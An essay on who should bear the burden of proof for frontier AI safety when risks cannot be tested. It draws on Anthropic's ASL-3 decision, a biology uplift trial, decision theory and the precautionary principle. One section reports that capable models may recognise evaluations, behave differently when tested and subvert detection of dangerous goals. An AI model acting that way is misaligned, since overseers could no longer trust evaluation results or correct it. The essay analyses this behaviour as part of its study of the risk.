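# Who should bear the burden of proof on AI safety when the risks cannot be tested

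## What is a burden of proof, and when does it decide the outcome?

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed claim. The side that bears it loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. Courts developed the idea, but it applies wherever people have to act before they know all the facts.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises the problem. Some researchers argue for a risk claim, that these models or their successors could cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses them to build a weapon or because they are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. A developer that releases a model makes, at least implicitly, the safety claim that the chance of catastrophe from it is acceptably low. Often nobody can test either claim before the system exists, and sometimes not afterwards either. People then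 disagree about who has to make the case and what should happen if neither side can.

### Burden, standard and default

In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the case must be to meet that burden, is proof beyond reasonable doubt. The default, meaning the outcome if the prosecution falls short, is acquittal. The defence does not have to prove innocence and can win without calling a witness. In a civil suit for damages, the party bringing the claim usually still bears the burden, but the standard drops to "more likely than not", so a person can be ordered to pay damages on evidence too weak to convict them.

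Most of the time the burden of proof makes no difference, because it affects the outcome only when the evidence leaves the question open. Whichever side had the burden, a court would acquit a burglary suspect who was in a foreign prison on the day of the crime, and convict one who had confessed and was clearly caught on film.

Let *p* be the probability that a system causes a catastrophe and *t* the highest probability that society will accept. Suppose the evidence narrows *p* to a range, at the level of confidence that the standard of proof demands. If the whole range lies below *t*, the developer has shown safety and may proceed, even if the burden was on developers. If the whole range lies above *t*, the critics have shown danger, even if the burden was on them. If the range includes values on both sides of *t*, neither side has made its case, and the side that bears the burden loses.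 A stricter standard widens the range, so the burden matters in more cases. A developer who could easily show with 60% confidence that *p* is below *t* may never be able to show it with 99.9% confidence.

Defaults also differ in how strict they are. A rule might keep an unproven system off the market, allow its release with extra safeguards, or allow its release only to vetted customers. Two people who agree that developers bear the burden can still disagree about whether an unproven system should be banned or released with filters.

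Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of the safety policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He uses the term "grey zone" for the state in which nobody can make a good case that a risk is low or a convincing case that it is high. He thinks the zone could be very wide, and expects Anthropic to spend a long time in it.

### What to believe and what to permit

The AI debate often confuses what to believe about a risk with what anyone may do while the risk is unresolved. Belief comes in degrees and should follow the evidence, while permission is usually a yes or a no that follows from a rule. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still vote to acquit. Similarly, two people might both put the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at one in a thousand. One thinks the developer should withhold the model until it can show that the risk is lower, and the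 other thinks the developer may go ahead because nobody has shown that the risk is higher. They agree about the risk and disagree about who has the burden of proof, though more evidence about the model might still end their dispute.

A failed argument for safety does not show that a system is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development as "very low". The rating rested on the limits of its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence for those limits was getting thin. On one internal test suite, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months. In an external review that May, METR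 (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. Someone who accepts METR's judgement can still think that the risk was very low, but cannot say that Anthropic had shown it.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of proof of danger as proof of safety. A clean test result is evidence of safety only to the extent that the test would probably have detected the danger if it existed.

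### Why some claims resist testing

Many claims about AI risk are ordinary empirical claims that researchers can check. Others resist testing, for reasons that come up again and again.

The most basic obstacle to testing is that the system in question does not exist yet. Researchers can study today's models and extrapolate, but extrapolation is a matter of judgement, and some dangerous abilities may appear only in much more capable systems. In its risk report, for example, Anthropic considers it at least plausible that AI able to automate nearly all research would bring major and lasting shifts in the global balance of power, but its staff could not agree on a probability.

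A capable system may also behave differently during a test if it can tell evaluation from real use and has some reason to look harmless. The evaluation would then show only how the system behaves when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic tracks how often its models remark that someone may be evaluating them, and found the rate especially high in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that makes such remarks isn't necessarily cheating on the test. Still, the company warns that its methods for detecting dangerous goals suit models of present ability, and that more capable models may be better able to subvert them.

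Finally, the permanent loss of human control over AI could happen at most once, and it would leave no chance to correct the design and try again. Engineers measure how often turbine blades fail by running many of them until they break, but nobody can measure a failure rate for an event that cannot be repeated. Researchers cannot stage a smaller catastrophe either, so they have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task and then argue about how well the stand-ins represent it.

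All of this counts equally against safety claims. A developer cannot measure the safety of a model that it has not trained. A good score from a model that recognises tests is what one would expect from a harmless model and also from a harmful one that conceals it. Years of uneventful use fit the view that catastrophe is impossible, but they also fit the view that it is rare, or that it awaits a more capable system. A critic who complains that the developer cannot prove safety and a developer who complains that the critic cannot prove danger may both be right, so untestability alone does not tell us which of them should lose. (Whether a fear that no test could refute deserves any weight is a further dispute.)

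Testability is a matter of degree, though, and even existing models can pose risks that are only partly testable. The best-documented example involves a real model and a danger that researchers could run experiments on.

### The 2025 activation of ASL-3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. One capability threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic explained at the time that a model also needed these protections if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was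 safe.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier that year, did not need the stricter protections. With Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. In one experiment, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Scores with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as high, below the threshold of 2.8. If we take the margin at face value and hold the internet group at 25%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.0, so it could be above or below the threshold. Every plan also contained critical failures. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model over three days saw substantially more risk at some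 stages of the process, along with errors that would stop many would-be attackers.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed it. Under the opposite default, which would leave a model alone until someone showed that the risk was high, Opus 4 would have gone out under ASL-2. The practical difference was this:

| | Safety not shown, so restrict (ASL-3) | Danger not shown, so permit (ASL-2) |
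|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block weapons-related help; a bug bounty for ways round them | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Theft of the model | More than 100 security controls, aimed at sophisticated attackers without state backing | Defences against opportunistic theft |
| Release | Yes | Yes |

Customers got the model either way. Because of the burden, Anthropic used some computing power, did a good deal of engineering and occasionally blocked a legitimate question. If the default had been to withhold the model, the same uncertainty would have kept it off the market over a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

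In February 2026, nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort and a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky did not name the trial and called its results forthcoming, but it was almost certainly one whose results had come out six days earlier. Anthropic had said in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study with the non-profit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the published trial lists the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders.

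That trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

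This is good news to some extent, but the researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial could not detect much. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose someone initially thought AI was equally likely to double those odds or to have no effect. A non-significant result has a 64% chance of occurring if AI doubles the odds and about a 95% chance if it has no effect, so learning only that the result was non-significant should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The trial's more detailed results show that people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated their success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the internet group, with a 95%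 range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a regulator set the threshold at a doubling, that range would include values both above and below it.

The trial had a moderate effect on what people believed about the risk. A co-author writing for METR (2026) reported that it surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the results and one another's predictions.

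The evidence also became outdated quickly. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right DNA fragments for a cloning task and that only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method. Bad advice from the models accounted for part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. We should therefore be reluctant to apply a reassuring result about mid-2025 models to their successors.

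None of this changed what Anthropic's rule required. The company could have removed the protections by concluding that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it never reached that conclusion, and in February 2026 it still described its uncertainty about the model's real risk as significant. That month it rated the risk from its models, with the safeguards in place, as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers had not been running from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms through which contractors rate the models' answers. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse there, but it corrected February's rating to "low".

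### Three answers

People who accept that such cases will recur give three main answers about who should lose when the evidence does not settle the matter. The first is that the developer must show that its system is acceptably safe, and restrictions apply until it does. Under this rule, Opus 4 gets the extra protections from the first day. The second is that whoever wants a restriction, such as a regulator or critic, must show the danger, and the developer may proceed until they do. Opus 4 then goes out with baseline safeguards. The third is that the burden shifts from the critic to the developer. The critic must first make a triggering case, an initial showing that falls short of proof, and the developer must then answer it or accept the restriction. The result for Opus 4 would have depended on what counts as a trigger. The weapons-planning experiment might well have been enough if the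 critic needed only a credible experimental sign of danger, but it would not have been enough if the critic had to show that novices could do the laboratory work.

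## Why should the developer have to show safety?

The case for putting the burden on developers usually starts by comparing the harm from two possible mistakes. A false alarm deprives people of a safe and useful system, perhaps only for a while, whereas a missed danger could kill a great many people, and nobody could undo it. If missing a danger is much worse, it seems reasonable to demand more evidence for releasing a system than for holding it back.

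### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s under the name "inductive risk", Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, evidence from a sample might be strong enough to pass a batch of ball bearings for roller skates, but equally strong evidence might not be enough to pass a batch of polio vaccine.

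Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used the example of dioxin. Toxicologists compare cancer rates in dosed and undosed animals, and they have to choose how large a difference counts as real. A strict level of statistical significance gives fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and a lax one does the reverse. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both.

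The laboratory trial of novices shows the same trade-off. It was much more likely to miss a doubling of the odds of success than to report an effect that did not exist. That balance suits a journal trying to keep false findings out of the literature much better than it suits a company deciding whether to remove its safeguards, at least if missing a doubling is the more harmful error.

Jeffrey (1956) raised a serious objection to Rudner's argument in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to whoever has to act, because how bad a mistake would be depends on the act. For example, the same evidence that a vaccine contains no live virus might justify injecting pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis does not specify who will get the vaccine. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025),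 in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, warned that letting social values set the standards of evidence invites wishful thinking and may end scientific debates too early.

Douglas replies that scientists choose methods and classify ambiguous data before anyone else sees a result, so officials cannot correct for those choices later. In Anthropic's weapons-planning experiment, for example, if the company had set its threshold at 2.5 instead of 2.8, the same data would have put the model above it.

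Assigning a burden of proof doesn't require settling this dispute. Jeffrey's objection is about what scientists should assert, whereas a company or regulator deciding on a release is acting, and Jeffrey agrees that a rational choice between acts weighs the value of the outcomes. His version is arguably the better one for AI, because researchers can report the probability as honestly as they can, and whoever decides what to do can then openly weigh the consequences of error.

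### Price's low bar and the Challenger estimates

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies the idea to public debate, arguing that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price was answering an editorial in *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thought the editors could justifiably dismiss warnings from several leading AI researchers only if they were extremely confident that the warnings were wrong, and he saw no sign that they had the expertise to be that confident. Price calls this an asymmetric burden of proof, though strictly it concerns the standard of proof.

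His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the seals in a booster rocket to fail. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected and the managers overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe.

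NASA's management told the commission that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

The example is a limited guide to AI. People remember the warnings that came true, but not the launches that went well despite engineers' objections. Price also points out that Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted. No one has that kind of knowledge of an AI system that does not exist yet.

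Price uses commercial aviation to suggest what level of risk might be acceptable. There are about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as "a very crude upper bound" for AI that could threaten the species. It is crude because it is a risk per flight, and it is unclear what the equivalent of a flight would be. If it is the release of a model, and developers release 20 frontier models a year, the annual risk would be 1 in 500,000. The comparison also leaves out what people would lose by not flying, or by not having the AI.

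### Deriving the threshold

A simple calculation brings in both costs. Let *p* again be the probability of catastrophe, *L* the cost of a missed danger and *B* the cost of a false alarm, meaning the benefit people lose when a safe system stays on the shelf. Releasing the system has an expected cost of *pL*. Withholding it costs *B* if it was safe, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Withholding is therefore better when

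*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The table shows how the threshold changes with this ratio. To make the ratios easier to picture, the last column assumes that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people and that only deaths count.

| *L* divided by *B* | Withhold if *p* is above | Cost of a false alarm in lives |
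|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 billion |
| 10 | 9.1% | 800 million |
| 100 | 1.0% | 80 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

Price's aviation figure thus corresponds to a false alarm that costs about 800 lives. Someone who expects AI to cure common diseases will think that far too low. (If *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, which causes trouble of its own.)

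The arithmetic does not inherently favour caution. Jeffrey also used it to defend taking a chance. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort wasted in a failed search, it is rational to search even when the probability of success is only about 0.001. High stakes alone do not justify caution either. As the legal economist Louis Kaplow (2012) observed of criminal trials in *Burden of Proof*, multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number does not change which side is greater. The argument works only if the consequences are unequal, and people dispute that they are.

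The most direct challenge is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are considered. As a simplified example, a person might expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 400 with a safe one. That person would lose 40 years in a catastrophe, but would miss out on 360 if a safe system were permanently withheld. Building superintelligence would therefore increase their life expectancy as long as the probability of catastrophe was below 360/400, or 90%.

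The result changes a great deal if a false alarm causes only a delay. Suppose the same person has a 1% chance of dying during a year's wait. They then lose about 3.6 expected years by waiting, and the threshold drops from 90% to about 8%, assuming a year is long enough to find and remove the danger. If the extra year would prevent only a fraction *r* of the catastrophes, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *rL*). With *r* at one in ten, it rises to 47%. If nobody would learn anything during the year, no probability of catastrophe could justify the wait. The case for holding a system back therefore depends heavily on whether someone will use the time to produce evidence or make the system safer.

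*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a case with a very small risk of immediate extinction and a larger risk fifty years later if people turn out to be unable to correct the AI. It finds that society should accept the technology only if the probability that people can't correct it is below 1.2%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but stresses how speculative any such number is. These thresholds differ so widely because the models rest on different assumptions about *B* and *L*, in particular about whether to count future generations, whose loss would make *L* much larger.

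The argument from unequal harms shows only that "more likely than not" is the wrong standard for catastrophic risks, unless a false alarm would be about as bad as the catastrophe. For anyone who gives much weight to future generations, or who thinks a false alarm would mean a short and useful delay, the right threshold is probably a few percent at most.

### Why a threshold does not assign the burden

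None of this determines who must supply the evidence. Someone who always applied the formula to a single best guess of *p* would hardly need a burden of proof, since the guess would be above or below the threshold. Kaplow makes this point about licensing decisions, where in his analysis the default matters only when there is an exact tie. The burden of proof matters in practice because somebody has to produce the evidence behind *p*, and because people who disagree about *p* still need a decision.

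In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) argue that who bears the burden of proof is logically independent of how certain the court must be. They imagine a lawsuit in which each side could cheaply produce a perfectly accurate record of what happened, such as a videotape, and both expect the plaintiff to win if nobody does. If the defendant then doesn't produce the tape, the court can conclude that it supports the plaintiff, whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%.

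A rule about who bears the burden therefore needs its own justification. Kaplow's article is mostly about how strong the evidence must be, but his method is useful here too. He compares how each rule would affect people's behaviour and the number of each kind of error, then chooses the rule with the best overall effects. When courts punish past conduct, a lower standard for liability deters more harmful acts but also "chills" useful ones, because innocent people fear mistaken punishment. When an authority licenses future conduct, the main question is how many harmful and harmless acts it will block. The standard for refusing permission should then be low when the possible harm is great. In Kaplow's example, an examiner should need more convincing before licensing someone to drive a vehicle carrying hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

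Refusing to approve an AI model's release stops that model, and the prospect of refusal affects what developers build in the first place. Kaplow notes both effects in the approval of medicines, where the rule influences which research projects companies fund. A demanding rule for AI might lead developers towards designs that are easier to check. It might also discourage harmless projects whose developers cannot afford the checks. Which effect would be larger is an empirical question, and it probably depends on how much the required evidence costs.

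### The developer has the information

A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it did not publish. It can run new experiments before outsiders have access to the model, and can change the design to make the model easier to examine. Courts often give the burden to the side that can produce the evidence more cheaply. Hay and Spier cite American income-tax disputes, in which taxpayers usually have to prove their figures, even though the tax authority brings the claim, because they know more about their own finances.

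However, their model does not favour developers' bearing the burden as clearly as one might expect. The side with the burden presents evidence only when the evidence supports it. If critics have the burden, somebody has to pay for a full demonstration only when a system is dangerous. If developers have it, they have to pay every time a system is safe. Hay and Spier would therefore give the burden to the critic when

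probability of danger × critic's cost of proof < probability of safety × developer's cost of proof.

If one system in 100 is dangerous, the developer should bear the burden only if proof would cost the critic more than 99 times what it would cost the developer. That could well be true for a critic without access to the model, but it is a demanding condition.

Hay and Spier's model, however, assumes that the evidence is conclusive and that both sides know what it contains, so the right side wins either way and only the cost of litigation is left to minimise. In the hard AI cases, the evidence is incomplete and people are worried about mistakes. A missed danger would matter far more than a few million dollars spent on unnecessary testing.

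Incomplete evidence also weakens the information argument. A developer's silence is evidence of danger only if the developer could have shown that its system was safe. When no known test would settle the question, even an honest developer with a harmless model has no conclusive evidence to present, so its silence reveals very little. The developer is still the party best placed to reduce the uncertainty, but this supports a duty to run tests and disclose the results more strongly than it supports a rule that the developer loses whenever doubt remains.

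A critic could also argue that it is easier to make developers share information than to shift the burden of proof to them. The law could force developers to open their records and models to outsiders, who would then have to make the case for a restriction. Civil courts already let each side demand evidence from the other, but Hay and Spier point out that this has drawbacks. An outsider may have to search through piles of files when the company knows which ones matter. They also describe an intermediate arrangement used in some discrimination cases. Once employees show that their employer treated them differently from comparable colleagues, the employer must produce evidence of a legitimate reason. A triggering case in AI would work in much the same way.

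Giving the developer the burden of proof does not make its evidence trustworthy. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. Insurance may be a poor remedy for catastrophes that might leave nobody to claim, but the complaint is sound, because the developer has the best information about its system and the best opportunity to choose which of it others see.

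### The developer profits from going ahead

A developer collects revenue and gains on its rivals if a release goes well, but most of the loss falls on other people if it goes catastrophically wrong. The developer therefore has reason to accept more risk than the public would, and perhaps to underestimate the risk, as NASA's managers seem to have done.

Developers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, which gives them some reason for care, but not enough. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole. Someone who hopes that AI will greatly extend his own life, and who doesn't count future generations, has a higher threshold in the formula above even if he estimates *p* honestly.

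Who bears the burden of proof affects what a developer gains from safety research. If critics have to prove danger, a developer that looks hard for problems may give them the evidence they need, while one that doesn't look can truthfully say it has found no problems. If the developer has to show safety before release, it loses sales if it doesn't know whether its system is safe. On its face, this seems to me the most practical of the arguments, because it doesn't require people to agree on the probability of catastrophe.

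A good objection comes from the economics of law. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way of influencing how people behave beforehand. He finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the *other* party bears the burden of proof. Existing law mostly fits this pattern. An injured plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was negligent, and the defendant has to prove any claim that the plaintiff was careless too. Applying the finding directly to AI would put the burden on the developer's critics.

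But lawsuits of this kind come after the harm, and they work because people fear having to pay. After a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to sue in, and no company could pay for the damage. Kaplow distinguishes punishing past conduct from licensing future conduct, and a release decision is closer to licensing because it has to prevent harm in advance. Sanchirico's result therefore applies better to ordinary harms, such as a model giving bad medical advice, than to the catastrophes at issue. For both kinds of harm, a developer that must persuade a regulator has an incentive to produce persuasive evidence, which does not always make the system safer.

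### The people at risk have not agreed to it

Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests another argument. A patient can weigh the risks of an operation and refuse it, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would affect have never been asked whether they accept the risk, and many of them would get only a small share of the benefits. On this view, anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk owes them a justification, and it isn't enough to say that those people haven't proved the danger.

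The philosopher Toby Ord takes a strong version of this position in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in place until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy it would need to build such a system.

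Requiring consent from everyone put at risk seems too strict, because it would stop almost everything, including driving and running power stations. Withholding an AI system also affects people who have not agreed, such as patients it might have helped. Defenders of the consent requirement can answer that ordinary risks are small, that most people both impose and benefit from them, and that victims can usually claim compensation. Those conditions fail for a catastrophe that kills the people who would be compensated.

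Even so, the argument supports public control over the decision more directly than a burden on developers. A company could prove that the risk was one in a million even if nobody had agreed to bear it, and a well-informed public might vote to accept a risk of one in a hundred. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects on similar grounds that developers now choose the categories of risk, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient. Requiring developers to show safety would place no real burden on them if they could set the standard themselves.

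### An early statement of the position for AI

Akash (2023) combined several of these arguments in an online post, *Reframing the burden of proof*. Some people who worked on tests for dangerous abilities seemed to assume that a model was safe if the testers found nothing wrong. Akash thought this was a dangerous precedent because the possible harms were far more extreme than the benefits of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner, the tests might never detect every danger, and developers would have more money, expertise and access than independent auditors. Akash therefore argued that developers should have to provide evidence of safety and that a government body, or one approved by a government, should review it, as happens with new medicines.

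A test that misses most dangers does little harm if the developer must make a positive case for safety and the reviewer knows how weak the test is, but it does much more if a clean result is all the developer needs.

Akash acknowledged that nobody could yet say concretely what evidence would show a model to be safe beyond reasonable doubt. One suggestion was that researchers might come to understand a model's internal workings almost completely. But without a standard that developers can meet, requiring them to show safety amounts to a ban, even if the proposal's supporters don't intend one.

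The United States came close to testing this in 2026, when the government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model and limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *What Should Be Done* said that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to show, and predicted that every request for a general release would be refused until there was a standard. The prediction was too pessimistic, since the government let Anthropic restore its withdrawn models on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), but the complaint about the missing standard still stands. If officials can declare a burden met or unmet as they please, they have power over companies they dislike. Kaplow notes that fear of such abuse is a familiar reason for making governments prove their case.

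### Caution without a prediction

These arguments can all justify caution, but they give hardly any reason to think that a catastrophe is likely. If one mistake would do more harm than the other, it makes sense to act at a lower probability of catastrophe, but this doesn't make a catastrophe more probable. A developer's profit from a release is a reason to discount its reassurances, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high. Price explicitly takes no side on whether the warnings about AI are correct.

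Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the best estimate for a system is 0.2%. The formula favours withholding the system, even though it has a 499 in 500 chance of being safe. A regulator who applied the rule correctly for many years would therefore restrict many harmless systems. Opponents would cite that record as proof that the fears were groundless, and the regulator could reply that such a record was to be expected under the rule.

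## What does the precautionary principle require, and what about the dangers of delay?

If a regulator restricts many harmless systems, how much that matters depends on how much people lose as a result. Environmental lawyers argued about this long before AI, mostly over the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before there is scientific certainty about it. Supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time there was, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

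### Versions of the principle

Governments adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle rules out only that reason for inaction. A government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much, or require critics to show that harm is more likely than not, since that standard is well short of full certainty.

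Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further in the *Wingspread Statement*. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. The harm does not have to be serious, nor the measures cost-effective. They also put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", but did not specify how strong the proof must be, so someone still has to choose a threshold. Some critics took the statement to require absolute certainty, which would stop nearly everything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, that is a misconception, because proponents would only have to show safety to a certain threshold.

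The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that all versions of the precautionary principle have the same three parts: a damage condition (how bad the feared effect must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence for it must be) and a remedy. If the threat meets both conditions, the remedy applies. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 fits this structure, as do proposals by the philosophers David Resnik and Martin Peterson that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

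| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| *Wingspread Statement* | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
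| Resnik | Serious | Scientifically plausible | Take reasonable measures |
| Peterson | Worse than a fixed limit | Any probability above zero | Remove the option from the list |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 rule | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Company cannot show the model is well below the threshold | Add stricter safeguards |

Two people can therefore both support the precautionary principle and disagree about nearly every case. Peterson's version would exclude a system with a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe, while Resnik's might require only better filters on a far more dangerous system.

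Some philosophers apply precaution to beliefs as well, and would give more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. Critics reply that this would distort people's beliefs over time. The extra weight is also unnecessary if, as Jeffrey proposed, researchers report probabilities and leave the weighing of consequences to whoever has to act.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues against a strong version that calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein points out that regulation also creates such risks. A new heart drug might have fatal side effects, but keeping it off the market might kill the patients it would have saved. The strong version forbids both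 approving the drug and refusing it, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice the risks of a new technology more readily than the risks they already live with.

He considers the weaker versions sensible but trivial, since hardly anyone believes that governments should wait for absolute proof. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the principle, disagrees because in many historical cases there was some evidence of harm, and opponents of regulation used the lack of conclusive proof to delay it.

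Defenders also say that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that few people hold. Most versions cover only severe dangers, and the risks of regulating are usually smaller than the risks of not regulating. For example, a pesticide might threaten damage severe enough to trigger the principle, while the slightly higher food prices from banning it would not.

This reply is weaker for AI, because people on both sides predict disasters. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to secret military programmes. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Some of these outcomes would meet any reasonable damage condition, so anyone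 applying a rule about severe threats has to compare the threats on each side.

### Evidence that precaution can kill

The classic study of the harm caution can do is by the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 examined amendments to American drug law. From 1962, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to estimate that about 40 a year would have appeared without the amendments, close to the previous average. The actual number was about 16. He then looked for an offsetting benefit. If the old system had let many useless drugs through, doctors should have stopped prescribing them as they gained experience, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the amendments left consumers worse off by the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

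Later researchers questioned how much of the fall was due to the law. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly halved research productivity, which is still a large effect. Defenders of the law also argued that many of the missing drugs would have had little medical value. A simple count gives a slightly altered antihistamine the same weight as the first effective treatment for a disease.

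Peltzman stated his main result in money. In 2008, Philipson and colleagues came closer to counting lives. They studied a 1990s reform that let the American drug regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from faster access to drugs and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that the regulator later withdrew as unsafe. Delay had evidently harmed patients, but companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, so the study is better evidence for reviewing applications quickly than for moving the burden of proof.

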